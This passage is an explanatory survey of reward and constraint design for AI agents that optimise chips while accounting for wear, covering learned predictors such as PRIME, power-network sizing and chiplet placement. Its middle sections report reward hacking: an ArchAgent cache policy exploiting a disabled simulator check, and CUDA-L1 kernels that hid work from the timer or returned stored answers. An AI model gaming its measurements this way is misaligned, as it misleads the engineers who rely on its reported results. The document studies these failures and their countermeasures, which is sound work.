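If an agent's score omits wear, a team can add it, for instance by using Black's equation as a fast lifetime predictor inside the reward. The score can still fail in two ways. The lifetime estimate may be wrong, and the agent may settle on the designs for which it is most wrong. The agent may also find a way to raise its measured performance without improving the hardware, as when a timer stops before the work has finished. The first problem calls for a more cautious predictor and the second for stricter measurement.

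Nearly all the published cases concern estimates of speed, because researchers have asked their agents to improve speed. These cases provide evidence about what optimisers do with a flawed score, but not about how chips wear.

### Why the winner's error is usually flattering

Suppose an agent compares designs that would all last six years, using an unbiased predictor whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. The agent keeps the design with the longest predicted life. Since the true lifetimes are equal, this is the design whose life the predictor overestimates most.

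| Designs compared | Average predicted lifetime of the winner | True lifetime of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 6 years |
| 100 | 8.5 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 9.2 years | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 9.9 years | 6 years |

An optimiser that picks the design with the best predicted score tends to pick one whose score is overestimated. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, which Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. It causes damage when the overestimate leads to a bad design being accepted.

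Suppose a buyer requires seven years of service, and the agent picks the fastest design that the predictor passes. Some candidates are overdriven, which makes them faster than all the rest, but they last only four years. If the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years, it overestimates an overdriven design's life by the three years needed to pass 2.3% of the time. An engineer who used the predictor to check one such design would almost certainly reject it. An agent that tries ten has a 21% chance that at least one will pass, and an agent that tries a hundred has a 90% chance. When one passes, the agent chooses a chip that lasts four years but has a predicted life of at least seven.

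Both examples assume that each design's error is independent of the others, but the errors of a surrogate model (a fast approximate predictor that replaces a slow simulation or physical test) tend to cluster. If a learned surrogate overrates one design, it probably overrates similar designs too, so an optimiser that builds on its best candidates moves further into the region where the surrogate is wrong. As with AlphaChip's proxy cost, running the surrogate again does not correct the error.

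### PRIME, a predictor trained against its own optimiser

Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, addressed this problem for AI accelerator design in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021). Their method, PRIME, designs an accelerator from records of past simulations and runs no new ones during the search.

The accelerator is a grid of processing elements with ten adjustable settings, such as the number of elements in each direction, the sizes of several memories and the bandwidth to external memory. The settings allow 452,760,000 combinations. Many are infeasible because the compiler fails or the chip can't be built, and usually only a simulation shows this. For each of nine neural networks, the team simulated randomly drawn designs and kept only the slowest feasible ones for training. That left at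 most 8,000 examples per network, and only 557 for one network. The largest set covers about one design in 59,000.

The predictor $f_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$. It takes a design's settings $x$ and returns a latency, the time the accelerator needs to run the application. Ordinary training makes the prediction errors small on the simulated designs but does not control them on the hundreds of millions of others. An optimiser that minimises predicted latency will therefore select designs whose predicted latency is far below their true latency.

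To see how much this matters, Kumar and colleagues searched with an ordinary, unprotected predictor and then simulated the 256 designs it rated best. For one image-recognition network, the best of the 256 typically took 411 milliseconds, although the training records already contained a design that took 354. For an object-detection network, the figures were 1,140 and 780 milliseconds. The predictor can still be useful, since on the other seven networks it led to designs better than any in the records. But the researchers could not have told from its predictions alone which two searches had failed.

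PRIME changes what the predictor learns. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{feasible}}\left[(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2\right] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{found}}\left[f_\theta(x^-)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{infeasible}}\left[f_\theta(x')\right],$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one group of designs.

The squared term is the ordinary one. It pulls the prediction for each feasible design $x_i$ towards its simulated latency $y_i$.

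The term with $\alpha$ corrects predictions that look too good. Before each update of the predictor, an optimiser moves 23 candidates five steps towards lower predicted latency, and the candidate with the lowest prediction becomes $x^-$. Because of the minus sign, training reduces the loss by raising the predicted latency of $x^-$, which makes that design less attractive to the optimiser. The optimiser then finds the next suspiciously fast design, and training raises that prediction too.

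The term with $\beta$ also raises the predicted latency of infeasible designs $x'$ so that the search avoids them. Earlier methods discarded these designs because they have no latency to learn from, but PRIME uses them as negative examples.

Lower latency is better, so the dangerous error is a prediction that is too low, and both minus signs push predictions up. Kumar and colleagues write of "overestimation" and of an optimiser that maximises $f_\theta$, which suits a score where higher is better, but their pseudocode picks the candidate with the lowest prediction, as latency requires.

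The squared term keeps this pressure from distorting the predictions for known designs much. If a simulated design with latency $y$ is also used as $x^-$, and the two terms have equal weight, the sum $(f-y)^2-\alpha f$ is smallest at $f = y+\alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 5$, the highest value the team tried, the prediction for a 300-millisecond design rises only to 302.5. Far from any simulated design, the squared term does little to limit the increase, and some predictions grew towards infinity until the team capped them.

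Including the designs that the optimiser found and including the infeasible designs both helped in most cases. For the image-recognition network, the full method reached 299 milliseconds, compared with 435 without the optimiser's designs and 322 without the infeasible ones. Leaving out the optimiser's designs did more harm than leaving out the infeasible ones on seven of the nine networks.

PRIME reduced latency by an average factor of 1.54 compared with simulator-driven search, but two speech-recognition networks account for most of that gain. On those, an evolutionary search that queried the simulator got stuck at 771 and 865 milliseconds, while PRIME reached 133 and 131. Running four times as many simulations barely improved the evolutionary search. On the other seven networks, PRIME's average advantage over the evolutionary search works out at about 4%, and PRIME did slightly worse on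 two of them. The stronger argument for PRIME is therefore the time it saves. It cut simulation time by 93% on the network where the team compared the two methods, and by 99% when one accelerator had to serve seven networks. These figures count the time spent running the trained predictor but not the time spent on the original simulations, which a company could reuse for later designs.

### Learned predictors since PRIME

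*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of methods that optimise from stored data, includes accelerator design among the field's test problems, with a simulator scoring the designs. For some other problems, such as the crashworthiness of cars, a surrogate model scores them instead. A method can score well on those problems by exploiting the surrogate's errors, so a high score is weaker evidence that the method resists errors that make designs look better than they are.

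Some newer systems generate designs directly. *DiffAxE* (2025) describes a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, that produces an accelerator for a requested level of performance. Its designs came within 5.45% of the target in design spaces of about $10^{17}$ possibilities. This is good accuracy for targets similar to those in its training data, but requesting an accelerator much faster than any training example would bring back the problem that PRIME addresses.

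In *ApproxGNN* (2025), predictions stayed largely accurate under optimisation. Its predictors estimate the power and output quality of an image filter built from deliberately inexact arithmetic circuits, which save energy. After general training alone, their predictions had correlations of 0.94 with true power and 0.83 with true quality. After further training on 1,000 random versions of the filter, these rose to 0.96 and 0.98, and the designs that an evolutionary search selected performed much as predicted. A modest number of examples from the right design space may therefore be enough when a team can get them easily.

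That condition is often not met. *Beacon* notes that both learned predictors and search methods need many samples, which makes them hard to apply to packages that combine several different chips, where each evaluation is resource-intensive. Lifetime data is even harder to collect, because a physical measurement can take months and destroys the part being tested.

### What a cautious lifetime predictor would need

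Kumar and colleagues optimised speed under a limit on chip area. To apply their idea to lifetime, engineers would first have to reverse the signs. Let $g_\phi(x,m)$ be the predicted lifetime of design $x$ under mission profile $m$, and let $T_i$ be a known lifetime. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[(g_\phi(x_i,m_i)-T_i)^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_\phi(x^-,m)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_\phi(x',m)\right].$$

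The dangerous error is now overestimating lifetime, so the plus signs push predictions down. The optimiser should look for $x^-$ among fast designs that the predictor rates as durable, since a throughput agent would choose those. Designs that exceeded the wire-current limits or burned out in tests could serve as $x'$.

One version of PRIME's predictor also takes a description of the application, including its size and number of operations, which lets PRIME design chips for networks that weren't in its training data. A lifetime predictor would similarly need the mission profile, which describes temperature, voltage and workload. It would also need more detail about the design than PRIME's ten settings, which don't include clock speed, supply voltage or wire width. Two chips with identical settings could therefore wear at very different rates.

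Finding values for $T_i$ would be harder. A team could calculate them with a physical model such as RAMP, which would produce thousands of examples quickly. The cautious training would then protect against the neural network's departures from RAMP, but not against RAMP's own errors. If RAMP overestimated the lifetime of a certain kind of wire, the squared term would train the predictor to do the same. Accelerated tests on real samples would avoid this, but they are slow, and most end before every part has failed. A part that survives the equivalent of eight years has a lifetime of at least eight years, but the squared term requires an exact value. For such parts, the team would have to replace the squared term with a penalty that applies only when the prediction is below eight years.

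A lifetime requirement also needs a more accurate predictor than PRIME's search does. Kumar and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by how well the predictor ranked designs it had not trained on, and accepted that its cautious predictions might not match the true values. Ranking is enough to find the fastest accelerator, but deciding whether a chip will last seven years requires a roughly correct estimate of its lifetime. If $\alpha$ is too small, fragile designs still pass, and if it is too large, the agent gives up speed for no benefit. The team would need lifetime data kept out of training to set this balance, and would need to reserve tests for the final candidates. PRIME's task was easier because it could simulate its 256 top-ranked designs and keep the best.

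### A loophole in a processor simulator

Even a detailed simulator can contain an exploitable error, and one design agent has found one during real hardware research. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes a system in which language models write and improve cache replacement policies. These rules determine what a processor discards from its cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A simulator called ChampSim replays recorded programs and measures throughput as the number of instructions the processor completes per clock cycle.

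One candidate, Policy12, seemed to beat Mockingjay, a leading policy, by 3% in one test setting and 4% in another. It did this by letting some written data skip the last level of cache, which ChampSim does not support. ChampSim includes a check for this, but the compiler removes the check when it builds the fast version of the simulator, which the researchers needed to test so many candidates. They also couldn't detect the fault from wrong program results, because ChampSim replays recordings and doesn't calculate results.

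The system also made real progress. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) reports that the original system beat the best earlier policies by 0.9% on single-core programs from the same benchmark suite, and by more than 5.3% on recordings of Google's multicore workloads. The false gain on the single-core programs was at least three times the genuine one. If the search had kept only its highest-scoring policy, it would have chosen Policy12 over the policies that worked.

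For this loophole, the researchers could rerun the few best policies in the slower build with the check switched on. *ArchAgent* warns that slow simulation becomes impractical for long, complex runs, and calls for faster and more accurate simulators. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open-source framework for hardware research with AI agents, likewise lists reward hacking under low-fidelity evaluation as an unsolved problem. It adds that simulators such as ChampSim give no reliable feedback on power, area or the slowest signal paths. An agent could not use such a simulator to get a sound estimate of heating, or therefore of wear.

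Policy12 is direct evidence that a hardware-design agent can exploit a false throughput reading. It would not have damaged a chip, and the researchers caught it before anyone built one.

### Gamed speed measurements in software

Agents that write software have produced more examples. The two studies below concern kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents do not change the processors, so the studies show how agents treat a speed measurement, not how they design hardware.

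*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to speed up GPU programs, with measured speed as the reward. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs moved some of their work to where the timer did not register it. The measured speedup was 18-fold, but the real speed of the computation had not changed. Other programs shrank the problem or returned stored answers from earlier runs. Outside users discovered that some programs postponed the calculation until after the timer had stopped.

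The team changed the timer to wait for all of a program's work and required a finished result before the clock stopped. When a program's reward jumped, a second model inspected the program, comparing it with a growing collection of known tricks. The team also limited how strongly any single high reward could influence training. With these changes, the final system still achieved an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold, far less than the faulty timer had shown.

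Some large speedups came from random fluctuations in the processor. If a program seemed more than three times as fast as the original, or more than twice as fast as the previous record, Li and colleagues measured it again on another processor of the same type and accepted the result only if the two readings differed by less than 10%. This directly counters the selection effect because a lucky error is unlikely to repeat. It works only against random errors, since a program written so that the timer missed its work would have shown the same false speedup on the second processor.

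A kernel can also be fast in isolation but lose much of that advantage, or crash, when used in a larger program. In September 2026 the company Weco AI tested this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that improve other agents. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks, giving 38 combinations of kernel and training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that gain in training or crashed.

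By this measure, the starting agent hacked in 55% of cases, an improved version in 39%, and the final version in 32%. A human-engineered agent hacked in 39%. With 38 cases in total, the drop from 55% to 32% means nine fewer cases of hacking.

The label also covers cases without deliberate gaming. A kernel may really be faster on the test input but lose its advantage when it has to share memory with the rest of the program. A 3% gain in isolation may also be due to chance. The rates of a third to a half therefore show how often a speedup measured on one part failed to carry over to the whole system, not how often agents cheated. Hardware engineers face the same difficulty when they estimate a circuit block's lifetime in isolation, because neighbouring blocks on the finished chip may heat it.

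Nobody had told the system to reduce reward hacking. Its outer loop kept a rewritten agent only if the agent's solutions did better on data it had never seen, which may have favoured real improvements, but Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. One rewrite lowered each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the leading candidates, to stop the agent from choosing a candidate that had scored well by luck. It never changed the choice in the recorded runs, because the candidates stayed in the same order. In another case, the agent found a broken scoring script and repaired it, so agents don't always exploit the faults they find in their evaluations.

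### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, avoided simulators by testing every candidate circuit on a real chip. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells of an FPGA to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without a clock or external components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

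Errors inflated some scores from the start. The best of the first 50 random circuits put out a constant voltage whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. The instrument that measured the output also treated the two tones slightly differently, so a circuit that just passed its input through earned some credit. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson adjusted the scoring to give them a score of zero.

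After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the circuit used only 32 cells and appeared to separate the tones perfectly when its output was viewed on an oscilloscope. Some of these cells had no connected path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which is included in the chip's logical description.

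The circuit had adapted to the conditions in which it evolved. In another region of the same chip its score fell by about 7%, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model. It worked perfectly across the range of roughly 10 °C it was exposed to during evolution, but at 43 °C and 23.5 °C its output flickered for one of the tones. These changes made the circuit less reliable without causing it to fail completely. Another member of the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance.

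Thompson measured his circuit on a real chip, and after the correction the measurements were accurate. But the score covered only one patch of silicon over one range of temperatures, and the search used whatever worked there. The circuit depended on exact delays, which change with ageing as well as heat, so wear might also have disrupted it, but Thompson did not test that. The search could not have damaged the chip, because the manufacturer had designed it so that no configuration could.

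To get a sturdier circuit, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He expected this to favour circuits that work in general, but warned that the chips could not cover every combination of conditions.

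## Rewards and constraints that take account of wear

Engineers can add wear to an agent's objective in several ways. Even with the same lifetime estimates, one formula can lead the agent to a chip that lasts and another to a chip that fails early. Researchers have tried such objectives on power wires, multi-chip packages and processors in use. Most of these studies aim for small area, short wires or low temperature. They show that an optimiser can respect a limit related to wear, but they are only indirect evidence about agents that pursue throughput.

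### Four ways to write the objective

Suppose an agent has found four designs for a buyer who needs seven years of service. A normal design has a throughput of 100. The current limit is the most current a wire can carry and still last seven years.

| Design | Throughput | Lifetime | Wires over the current limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 years | 0 |
| B | 110 | 7 years | 0 |
| C | 120 | 5 years | 2 |
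| D | 130 | 2 years | 3 |

The buyer wants B, the fastest design that lasts long enough. If the score is throughput alone, the agent picks D.

A weighted sum adds lifetime to the score:

$$R = \Theta + wL,$$

where $\Theta$ is the throughput, $L$ is the lifetime in years and $w$ is the throughput that a year of life is worth. With $w = 2$, D still wins, with 134 points. With $w = 3.5$ the agent picks C, and with $w = 5$ it picks A. No weight makes B win, because B beats C only if $w$ is above 5 and beats A only if $w$ is below 3.3. On a chart of throughput against lifetime, B lies just below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can never select such a design.

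A penalty per violation subtracts a fixed amount for each overloaded wire:

$$R = \Theta - \lambda N,$$

where $N$ is the number of wires over the limit and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each. With $\lambda = 6$, D scores 112 and B scores 110. The agent accepts 18 points of penalties to gain 20 points of throughput, so in effect it buys speed with three overloaded wires. B wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 6.7. But if the agent later finds a design with a throughput of 140 and three overloaded wires, $\lambda$ has to exceed 10. Engineers who set the penalty before the search can't know how much speed a violation will offer.

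A hard constraint avoids this exchange. The agent maximises $\Theta$ subject to $L \ge 7$, which rules out C and D however fast they are and leaves B as the best choice. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) state their problem this way in *CORE*, a method for designing AI accelerators, with a reward to maximise and a list of quantities that must not exceed zero.

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding form is a constrained decision process. The agent maximises its expected reward while the expected number of violations, $J_N$, stays at or below an allowance $d$. A common way to solve it is to use the penalty formula but let the training program adjust $\lambda$ after each round:

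$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_N - d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Take $d = 0$, $\eta = 1$ and a starting penalty of 2. The agent picks D, which has three violations, so $\lambda$ rises to 5. D still wins, by 115 to 110, and $\lambda$ rises to 8. Now B wins, by 110 to 106, and $\lambda$ stops changing.

Nobody had to guess the penalty, but the constraint applies to an average over the agent's designs. With $d = 1$, an agent that produces D a third of the time and B otherwise meets the constraint exactly, although a third of its designs would fail after two years, so engineers still have to check the design they intend to build.

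The remaining option is to let people make the trade-off. The agent collects the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. All four designs in the table belong to it. A design with a throughput of 105 and a life of six years would not, because B is better on both measures. The buyer can then pick B, which no weighted sum would have ranked first. This works well with two measures, but with many measures most designs end up on the front, so it does little to narrow the choice.

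### A power network sized by reinforcement learning

The power delivery network is the grid of metal wires that carries supply current to every part of a chip, and its wires are the most vulnerable to electromigration. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimization of Workload-Aware Power Delivery Networks*, Oran Hayes and colleagues describe an agent that narrows the wires while keeping them within a wear limit.

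Designers usually size the whole power grid for the worst case, which takes up metal that signal wires could use. Hayes and colleagues start from grids that already match the expected work. They simulate benchmark programs on processors with 4, 8 and 16 cores and record the power each part uses. Dividing the power by the supply voltage gives the current, so a core that uses 5 watts at 1 volt draws 5 amps. They give regions with higher power density a denser grid.

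The agent then changes only the widths. At each step it can widen or narrow a wire by a fixed amount or leave the network alone. A circuit simulator recalculates the currents and voltages, and the agent receives the reward

$$R_t = -A_n - \lambda_{EM}N_{EM} - \lambda_{IR}N_{IR}.$$

$A_n$ is the normalised wire area. $N_{EM}$ is the number of wires whose current density exceeds the electromigration limit, and $N_{IR}$ is the number of points where the voltage drops too far. The two $\lambda$ terms set the penalty for each violation. This is the same penalty form as in the example above, with area in place of throughput.

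The current limit comes from a surrogate model. The trustworthy but slow way to estimate the life of a wire is Korhonen's model, which calculates how mechanical stress builds up along connected wires as their atoms move. Solving its equations at every training step would take far too long. Hayes and colleagues therefore used it to generate a set of lifetimes and fitted Black's equation to them, in the shortened form $\text{MTTF} = A'J^{-n}$. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line,

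$$\log(\text{MTTF}) = \log(A') - n\log(J),$$

so ordinary linear regression gives $A'$ and $n$. The fitted line gives the highest current density the agent may use.

Hayes and colleagues tested the trained agent on networks it had not seen, and compared it with simulated annealing under the same objective and constraints.

| Cores | Area at the start | Area, agent | Area, annealing | Time, agent | Time, annealing |
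|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3330 | 0.1724 | 0.1450 | 73 s | 1,964 s |
| 8 | 0.3120 | 0.1728 | 0.1438 | 149 s | 3,894 s |
| 16 | 0.3050 | 0.1608 | 0.1425 | 295 s | 7,827 s |

The agent cut the average area by 47%, and none of its networks had an electromigration or voltage violation. Simulated annealing also avoided violations and cut the area by 55%, but took about 26 times as long. The agent's times exclude training, and Hayes and colleagues don't report how long training took. A company that sizes only a few networks might therefore save no time by training an agent.

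This is direct evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent can pursue its target hard and still keep to a modelled wear limit. It is weaker evidence about throughput, because narrower power wires don't make a chip faster by themselves. They only leave more room for signal wires, and that extra room might make the chip faster.

### Weak points in the power-network objective

None of the weaknesses below produced a violation in the reported tests. Except where a source is named, they are inferences from the formulas.

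The reward penalizes the number of violations, regardless of their severity. A wire carrying 1% more current than the limit adds one to $N_{EM}$, and so does a wire carrying twice the limit. By Black's equation with $n = 2$, the first wire loses 2% of its life and the second loses 75%. Once a wire is over the limit, the agent can keep narrowing it, with no further electromigration penalty, until the voltage drops too far.

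Whether the agent ever crosses the limit depends on the penalty. If narrowing a wire saves 0.002 of normalised area and $\lambda_{EM}$ is 0.001, violating the limit increases the net reward. Hayes and colleagues do not state their penalties, but these were evidently high enough for the networks they tested, since even the more thorough annealing search ended with no violations.

The agent also saves area by using up the safety margin. Wire lengths are fixed, so a 47% cut in area means the length-weighted average width fell by 47%. If every wire narrowed by that share and carried the same current, current density would rise by a factor of about 1.9, and lifetime would fall to 28% of its former value with $n = 2$, or to 53% with $n = 1$. The busiest wires probably narrowed by less, because the agent could take more metal from idle ones.

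Using up margin is acceptable in itself, since the aim was to remove surplus metal and a wire within its limit should last as long as required. But the surplus also protected the chip against errors in the lifetime model and the assumed workload. The annealed networks are even smaller and probably have less of this protection, so a better optimiser would make accurate limits more important. Having many wires near their limits also adds risk, because any one of them may fail first.

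Black's equation treats each wire segment separately, but stress in a real grid passes between connected segments. The fitted formula agreed well with Korhonen's model on the data that Hayes and colleagues compared. But a search can still end up at networks whose lifetime the formula overestimates, as happened with the unprotected latency predictors for accelerators. Running the slow model once on each finished network would reveal such overestimates and take little computation, but the study reports no such check.

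*EM-Reliability System Modeling and Performance Optimization for High-Performance Microprocessors*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, lists further problems with the equation. Its constants come from accelerated tests, although they change with temperature and current, and it leaves out the stress that manufacturing and packaging put on the wires. The paper also describes many lifetime estimates as too conservative because they treat a power grid as failed when its first wire fails. Current in a mesh can take another route, and the chip keeps working until the voltage drops too far.

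The shortened formula also omits temperature, so it sets the same current limit for a wire above a hot core as for one above a cool memory block, even though the hotter wire wears out sooner.

Finally, the result depends on the benchmark programs, which come from the PARSEC and SPLASH-2 collections. An earlier paper by the same group, *Workload-Aware Early-Stage Power Delivery Network Optimization via Architectural Power Traces* (2026), explains the two kinds of test. One uses the average power of each part while a program runs. The other uses the highest power of each chip tile, which is cautious because the tiles rarely peak together.

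Neither test covers a program that nobody simulated. With $n = 2$, a wire that is already at its limit loses 31% of its life if a customer's software sends 20% more current through it. The agent also removes the most metal from regions that the benchmarks leave idle, so a program that keeps one of those regions busy would do the most damage.

### Penalties that grow with the violation

Xiao and colleagues used a penalty that reflects severity. Their agent chooses the number of processing elements in an accelerator, the sizes of its memories and the way a neural network's calculations map onto them. If a design breaks a limit $h \le 0$, its reward becomes

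$$R = \mathbf{w}^{\top}U - \alpha_c h,$$

where $U$ is the list of simulated measures such as latency and area, $\mathbf{w}$ is their weights, $h$ is the amount by which the design exceeds the limit and $\alpha_c$ is the penalty rate. The limits in the experiments were areas of 0.2 mm² for small devices and 7.0 mm² for data centres. Some rules, such as the requirement that a tile of data in a lower memory level be no larger than the one above it, are built into the step that turns the agent's output into a design, so the agent can't break them at all.

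To test the graded penalty, Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a flat negative reward for any violation. Under the tight area limit, six of the fourteen searches then found no valid design in 40,000 attempts. A flat penalty is the same whether a design exceeds the limit by 1% or by a factor of ten, so the agent can't work its way towards valid designs.

The limits were on area, but the same formula would work for lifetime if $h$ were the number of years by which a design falls short. Its weakness is the opposite of the power-network reward's. A one-month shortfall adds almost no penalty, so the agent may settle on designs that fall just short of the requirement. Adding a fixed penalty for any violation to the graded one would discourage this, and a final check could reject any designs that still fall short.

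### Placing chiplets by temperature

Many large processors are now built from chiplets, small chips packaged side by side that work as one. Placing them close together shortens the wires between them but concentrates their heat. Several placement programs therefore balance wirelength against temperature, which is much easier to calculate than lifetime.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RLPlanner*, trained an agent that places the chiplets one at a time and then receives the reward

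$$R = -\lambda W - \mu\,\frac{\max(T-T_0,\,0)^c}{1+e^{-(T-T_0)}}.$$

$W$ is the total wirelength, $T$ is the highest temperature, $T_0$ is the temperature limit, and $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $c$ are constants. The expression is a weighted sum in which temperature counts only when it exceeds $T_0$.

The agent needs a temperature for every layout, and the standard simulator, HotSpot, takes 12.9 seconds to calculate one. Duan and colleagues used HotSpot in advance to tabulate how much a chiplet heats itself and how much it heats others at each distance. Adding up these contributions takes 0.1 seconds, and the resulting temperatures were off by about 0.25 degrees on average over 2,000 artificial systems.

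On eight test systems, the best version of the reinforcement-learning method improved the combined score by an average of 20.28% over simulated annealing with HotSpot. The average improvement fell to 9.25% when simulated annealing also used the fast thermal model, so much of the gain came from faster evaluation rather than reinforcement learning.

A one-sided temperature limit gives the agent no reason to make a layout cooler once it is below the limit. On a test system modelled on Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerator, the agent's layout had 16% less wire than the layout from annealing with HotSpot, but ran at 77.1 °C instead of 74.9 °C. For every method tested on this system, the published score is the same multiple of wirelength, so all the layouts must have been below the limit and temperature had no effect on their scores. By the Arrhenius relationship with an activation energy of 0.9 eV,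 the extra 2.2 °C speeds up wear by about 20%. That may be harmless if a chip at the limit still lasts long enough. On the other two systems with published temperatures, the same version of the agent produced layouts that were cooler and used less wire.

Hou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TDPNavigator-Placer*, split the work between two agents. Chiplets rated above 80 watts go to a thermal agent, whose reward is the reduction in the hottest temperature. The others go to a wirelength agent. The powerful chiplets come first, so that they can be spaced well apart. Hou and colleagues compare methods by their Pareto fronts, and also list individual results:

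| Method | Processor and memory system | System with several graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 138 m, 93.7 °C | 100 m, 90.7 °C |
| One agent, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 217 m, 102.8 °C | 151 m, 91.1 °C |
| Simulated annealing | 216 m, 94.9 °C | 97 m, 91.3 °C |
| Bayesian optimisation | 182 m, 109.8 °C | 165 m, 91.2 °C |

The single agent with a weighted sum did worse than the two agents on both measures in both systems. Poorly chosen weights alone can't explain this, because changing the weights would normally improve one measure at the expense of the other. The single agent also had a harder search, so the comparison does not show that weighted sums are at fault in general. For the system with several graphics processors, annealing found slightly shorter wires and the two agents found a slightly cooler layout, so someone has to choose between the two layouts.

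Designers can also set a hard temperature limit. *DiffChip* (Romano, Jain and colleagues, 2025) placed eight chiplets with a method that calculates how temperature responds to each small movement. The starting layout had 103 mm of wire and peaked at 86.0 °C. Minimising temperature alone lowered the peak to 75.4 °C but doubled the wire to 209 mm. Minimising wire with a limit of 82 °C gave 129 mm of wire and a peak of 80.8 °C.

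The method needs a smoothed version of the peak temperature, which is about 5 °C too low, so Romano and colleagues set the limit to 77 °C instead of 82 °C. With a limit of 82 °C, the optimiser could have accepted layouts that reached about 87 °C while the constraint appeared to hold. A hard constraint depends on the accuracy of the estimate it applies to, so a lifetime constraint would need the same kind of correction.

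Temperature is also only a proxy for lifetime. The processor that Srinivasan and colleagues simulated could stay below its temperature cap and still wear out too fast. Peak temperature doesn't reflect voltage, the current in the wires or how often the chip heats and cools. *ATMPlace* (2025) describes a placer that also accounts for warpage, the bending of the package as its materials expand by different amounts. Compared with two temperature-aware placers, it reduced warpage by 5% and 27%, and peak temperature by 3% and 13%.

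### Agents that manage wear during operation

Studies of running processors provide clearer evidence that a cooler chip does not always last longer. In these studies, the agent decides where and how fast programs run but does not change the hardware.

Das, Shafik and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Inter- and Intra-Application Thermal Optimization for Lifetime Improvement*, ran such an agent on a four-core Intel processor. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each state. The state combines estimates of ageing from sustained heat and of stress from heating and cooling, both based on temperature sensor readings. The actions assign parts of a program to particular cores and change the clock settings. The agent gets a penalty if either estimate reaches its worst range. Otherwise its reward depends on both estimates and on whether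 the program meets its performance target.

Das and colleagues compared their agent with Linux's standard settings and with Ge and Qiu's earlier learning agent, which controls temperature but ignores temperature swings. They calculated lifetimes from the measured temperatures, scaled so that an idle core lasts ten years. The last column below gives the sum of the two failure rates, which is pessimistic but allows a rough comparison.

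| Program | Manager | Average temperature | MTTF, sustained heat | MTTF, temperature swings | MTTF, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | Linux | 36.0 °C | 3.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Video decoding | Temperature only | 34.0 °C | 4.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| Video decoding | Das and colleagues | 34.2 °C | 4.4 years | 6.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Rendering | Linux | 69.2 °C | 0.7 years | 7.1 years | 0.6 years |
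| Rendering | Temperature only | 52.6 °C | 3.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Rendering | Das and colleagues | 50.6 °C | 3.6 years | 5.5 years | 2.2 years |

For video decoding, the temperature-only agent cooled the chip by 2 degrees but roughly halved its estimated life because it made the temperature swing more. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, temperature is a hackable proxy for lifetime here. For rendering, the same agent cooled the chip by 17 degrees, and the benefit of cooling outweighed the harm from the swings.

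Extending the processor's life sometimes made programs run more slowly. Rendering took 29% longer under Das and colleagues' agent than under Linux, while video decoding took about the same time. If that slowdown applies to the rendering job in the table, the processor would still do more than twice as much work before failing than under Linux, because its estimated life is over three times as long.

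*LifeGuard* (Rathore, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2019) applied reinforcement learning to a 256-core system, whose cores age differently because of small manufacturing variations and because some programs age them more than others. Compared with two earlier methods, the agent left 57% and 74% of the cores in better health, and the cores' combined clock speed was also higher. The share of healthier cores is an imperfect measure because, if a machine stops when its weakest core fails, improving three-quarters of the cores does not make the machine last longer unless the weakest is among them.

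### Lifetime as a budget to spend

A wear manager can also treat lifetime like money in a bank account. Lu, Lach and colleagues (2005), in *Temperature-Aware Modeling and Banking of IC Lifetime Reliability*, define the balance as

$$B(t) = \int_0^t \left(r_{\text{nominal}} - r(\tau)\right)d\tau,$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the rate at which the chip uses up its life at time $\tau$, and $r_{\text{nominal}}$ is the rate at which it would last exactly as long as required. Cool periods add to the balance and hot periods reduce it. As long as the balance is positive, the chip is on course to last.

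Liu and colleagues express the rate of wear as the required MTTF divided by the MTTF under current conditions. If a chip must last ten years but would last only four at full speed, each hour at full speed uses 2.5 hours of its life. In a low-power mode, the same chip would last 20 years, so each hour uses half an hour of life. After one hour at full speed, the chip needs three hours in the low-power mode to get back on schedule.

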